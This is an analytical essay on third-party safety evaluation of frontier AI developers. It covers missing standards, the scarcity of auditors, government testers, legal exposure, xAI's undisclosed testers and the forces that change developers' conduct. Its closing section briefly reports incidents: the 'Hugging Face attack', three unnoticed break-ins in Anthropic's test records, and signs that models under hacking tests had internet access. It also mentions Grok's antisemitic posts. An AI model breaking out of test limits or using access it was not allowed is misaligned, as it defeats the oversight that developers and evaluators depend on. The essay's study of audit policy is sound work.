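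### The lack of a standard

When Anthropic hired Accenture as an evaluator in September, it acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund such work. Without such standards, two competent assessors could examine the same company and reach conclusions that nobody can compare. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has likewise said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

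Anthropic's decision to go ahead anyway is the best argument against waiting for a standard. The State of AI, a commentary site, cites the history of SOC 2, the security report that most software companies now buy. At first there were no criteria, and the first firm to issue a report had no accreditation. Buyers had begun to demand more than the seller's word, and that demand funded the criteria and the assessors.

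OpenAI has written its own list of four areas for outsiders to assess. The list helps assessors see what the company considers important, but a company that picks the areas can leave out the one where it is weakest. Without a standard, assessors cannot certify a developer, but they can still check its public claims.

### The shortage of auditors

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026), a set of proposals for governments, says that self-assessment is not enough but that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a specialist to match each role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role.

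The available numbers suggest a shortage of qualified assessors. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI takes six people, about a third of the staff Brundage and colleagues counted in January, though Apollo may have grown since. METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Rules against conflicts of interest make the shortage worse, because people who understand frontier training have often learned it at a frontier developer. OpenAI's terms include cooling-off periods, and Anthropic suggests that governments consider them. Developers can also offer recruits shares, which a nonprofit can't.

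Freedman and Hadfield, by contrast, write that METR, Apollo, SecureBio, security companies and the big audit firms already have much of the expertise, but that the field lacks a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation. Freedman has an interest in this conclusion because he runs Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification organisations.

Recent spending suggests they are at least partly right. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, more than double UK AISI's £66 million budget. Spending on this scale will attract people, but they won't have several years' experience by January.

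The shortage is therefore a good reason to phase in audits, starting with the largest developers, but a weaker reason to delay them for years. In its framework, Anthropic proposes giving developers six months after a law takes effect to engage at least one qualified evaluator.

### Government as the right tester

Some of the knowledge that testers need is secret. If a model gives a detailed answer about nuclear weapons, a tester without a security clearance may be unable to tell whether it is correct. Anthropic writes in its framework that a government agency would ideally do the evaluators' work, and that government could eventually supplement or replace private evaluators. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work with such government bodies as key to the company's mission. UK AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards every week for months and had access to non-public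 tools, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025).

Neither company is known to have used this as an argument for excluding private assessors, and both also work with them. The argument would be weak because government testers publish little and the state may have motives other than safety. Anthropic's framework lists ways to limit an agency's power, such as letting it act only on specified violations or requiring it to go to court before it can restrict a model.

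Elon Musk's doubts about officials' technical judgment apply less to CAISI and UK AISI, which employ specialists. Government agencies are clearly the right testers for questions that involve classified information, but private assessors can examine most other questions and are more likely to publish their findings.

### Costs that rivals avoid

In February, Anthropic argued that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful will set the pace. This is a much stronger argument against pausing alone than against outside assessment. Even a thorough audit is cheap for a frontier developer. The developer would lose more if the assessor found a serious problem and it held back a profitable model while its rivals sold theirs.

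In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) commits Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone, but says that common standards and limits on the pace of development need coordination across the industry. Some of that coordination would also need government support to be legal. So although Anthropic has pressed this argument hardest, its head doesn't think it excuses a developer from letting assessors in.

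### Legal exposure

Fear of lawsuits is a plausible reason for developers to limit outside assessment, but it is an inference, because no developer is publicly known to have given that reason. If a company releases a model despite an auditor's written warning, the warning could become evidence that the company knew of the danger. Companies face the same problem in cybersecurity. After a hacker stole data on about 100 million Americans from Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers commissioned a report from the security company Mandiant. The next year, a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it. Cases like this give companies a reason to ask investigators to write less down.

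Some contract terms would fit such a fear. Anthropic may redact legally privileged material from evaluators' reports, and OpenAI must confirm what its employees say before Apollo can publish it. Both terms also have innocent explanations. Formal confirmation, for example, would let OpenAI correct an employee's mistake.

Anthropic's framework is evidence that fear of lawsuits is not the company's main reason for limiting outside assessment. In it, Anthropic recommends that compliance with federal AI rules not give a developer immunity or any presumption in its favour under other laws. A company worried mainly about lawsuits would probably ask for the opposite.

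Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) examines the barriers to independent evaluation and proposes safe harbours, which are legal protections for outside researchers. These protections matter most to testers who have no contract with the developer.

### xAI has given no reason

xAI has not publicly explained why it doesn't name its outside safety evaluators. In its current framework, effective from 30 June, xAI (2026) promises a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. It may also take "human expert red-teaming" into account, but it doesn't specify whether the experts would come from outside.

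The earlier version was slightly more open. In it, xAI (2025) said it might let "trusted third-party safety auditors" get answers that its models would refuse to give other users. The 2026 version omits that passage. It allows for giving "trusted parties, partners, and government agencies" a model's full functionality. That group could include auditors, but the 2026 version doesn't mention them.

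Musk's remarks are the closest xAI has to a company position. In September he called for rivals to test one another's models, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. That shows what he would prefer, but it doesn't explain why xAI keeps its current testers anonymous. He had also expressed support for Amodei's plan within hours of its publication, as Ough (2026) reports in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, so he can't be opposed to embedded evaluators in principle. Nothing xAI has published confirms the obvious guess that it is in a hurry to catch up with its rivals.

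In July 2025, after Grok had produced antisemitic posts, members of Congress asked xAI what safety tests it had completed before updating the model. Their letter, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), set a deadline of 11 August. xAI published a safety framework and the overdue Grok 4 model card on 20 August, though there is no evidence that the letter prompted either.

### What has changed developers' conduct

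Incidents have the clearest record of leading developers to accept more outside assessment. OpenAI let METR onto its premises after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's disclosure of the attack led Anthropic to search its own test records, where it found the three break-ins that had gone unnoticed for months. Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on the day it found signs that the models might have had internet access, and began discussions with METR. In September, Amodei gave two reasons for the plan that includes embedded evaluators: the Hugging Face attack and the speed at which AI had begun to improve AI.

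In June, Amodei called for compulsory third-party testing, citing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview as evidence that the measures companies had supported until then were no longer enough.

Pressure from staff and competitors probably matters too. Amodei made his September promise in the same week that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned of human extinction, and Altman made a similar pledge almost at once. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He is describing his own strategy and offers no figures, but OpenAI's pledge is an example of one company copying another. The pilot that followed was narrower, which suggests that a rival may copy an announcement more readily than its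 terms.

Rules have at least changed what developers write. xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU code, and its current framework follows that chapter in identifying its main risks. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its November pilot as a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord. He notes that it didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge and suspects a retreat from that pledge. Ough, a commentator, suggests that Amodei's plan might also "keep legislators off the labs' backs", but this is an inference, and Amodei's later request for a law requiring embedded evaluators makes it less convincing.

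Customers have helped bring about certificates, since companies build the scope of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit around the services customers ask about. But no customer is publicly known to have made a frontier developer accept a deeper assessment of severe risks.

Investors may become more important to outside assessment as developers sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic filed for a listing in October. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so a company has a reason to have its safety claims checked, or to make fewer of them. Two former OpenAI employees, Adler and Hedley, argue that SpaceX's investors need more disclosure to judge the safety risks from xAI. They call xAI's record "serious enough to warrant scrutiny" in a letter reported in *Former OpenAI Staffers Warn That xAI's Poor Safety Record Could Complicate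 SpaceX's* listing. xAI is not publicly known to have changed its testing in response.

Insurers have had the least visible effect so far. None is publicly known to have required a frontier developer to undergo an outside assessment. Freedman and Hadfield write that insurers have no trusted third-party basis for judging catastrophic AI risks. Fire insurers created such a basis for electrical products in the 1890s by backing the laboratory that became UL Solutions, because they needed to know which products would start fires. But they could learn from many past fires, whereas an insurer of frontier AI would have to price a catastrophe that has never happened.
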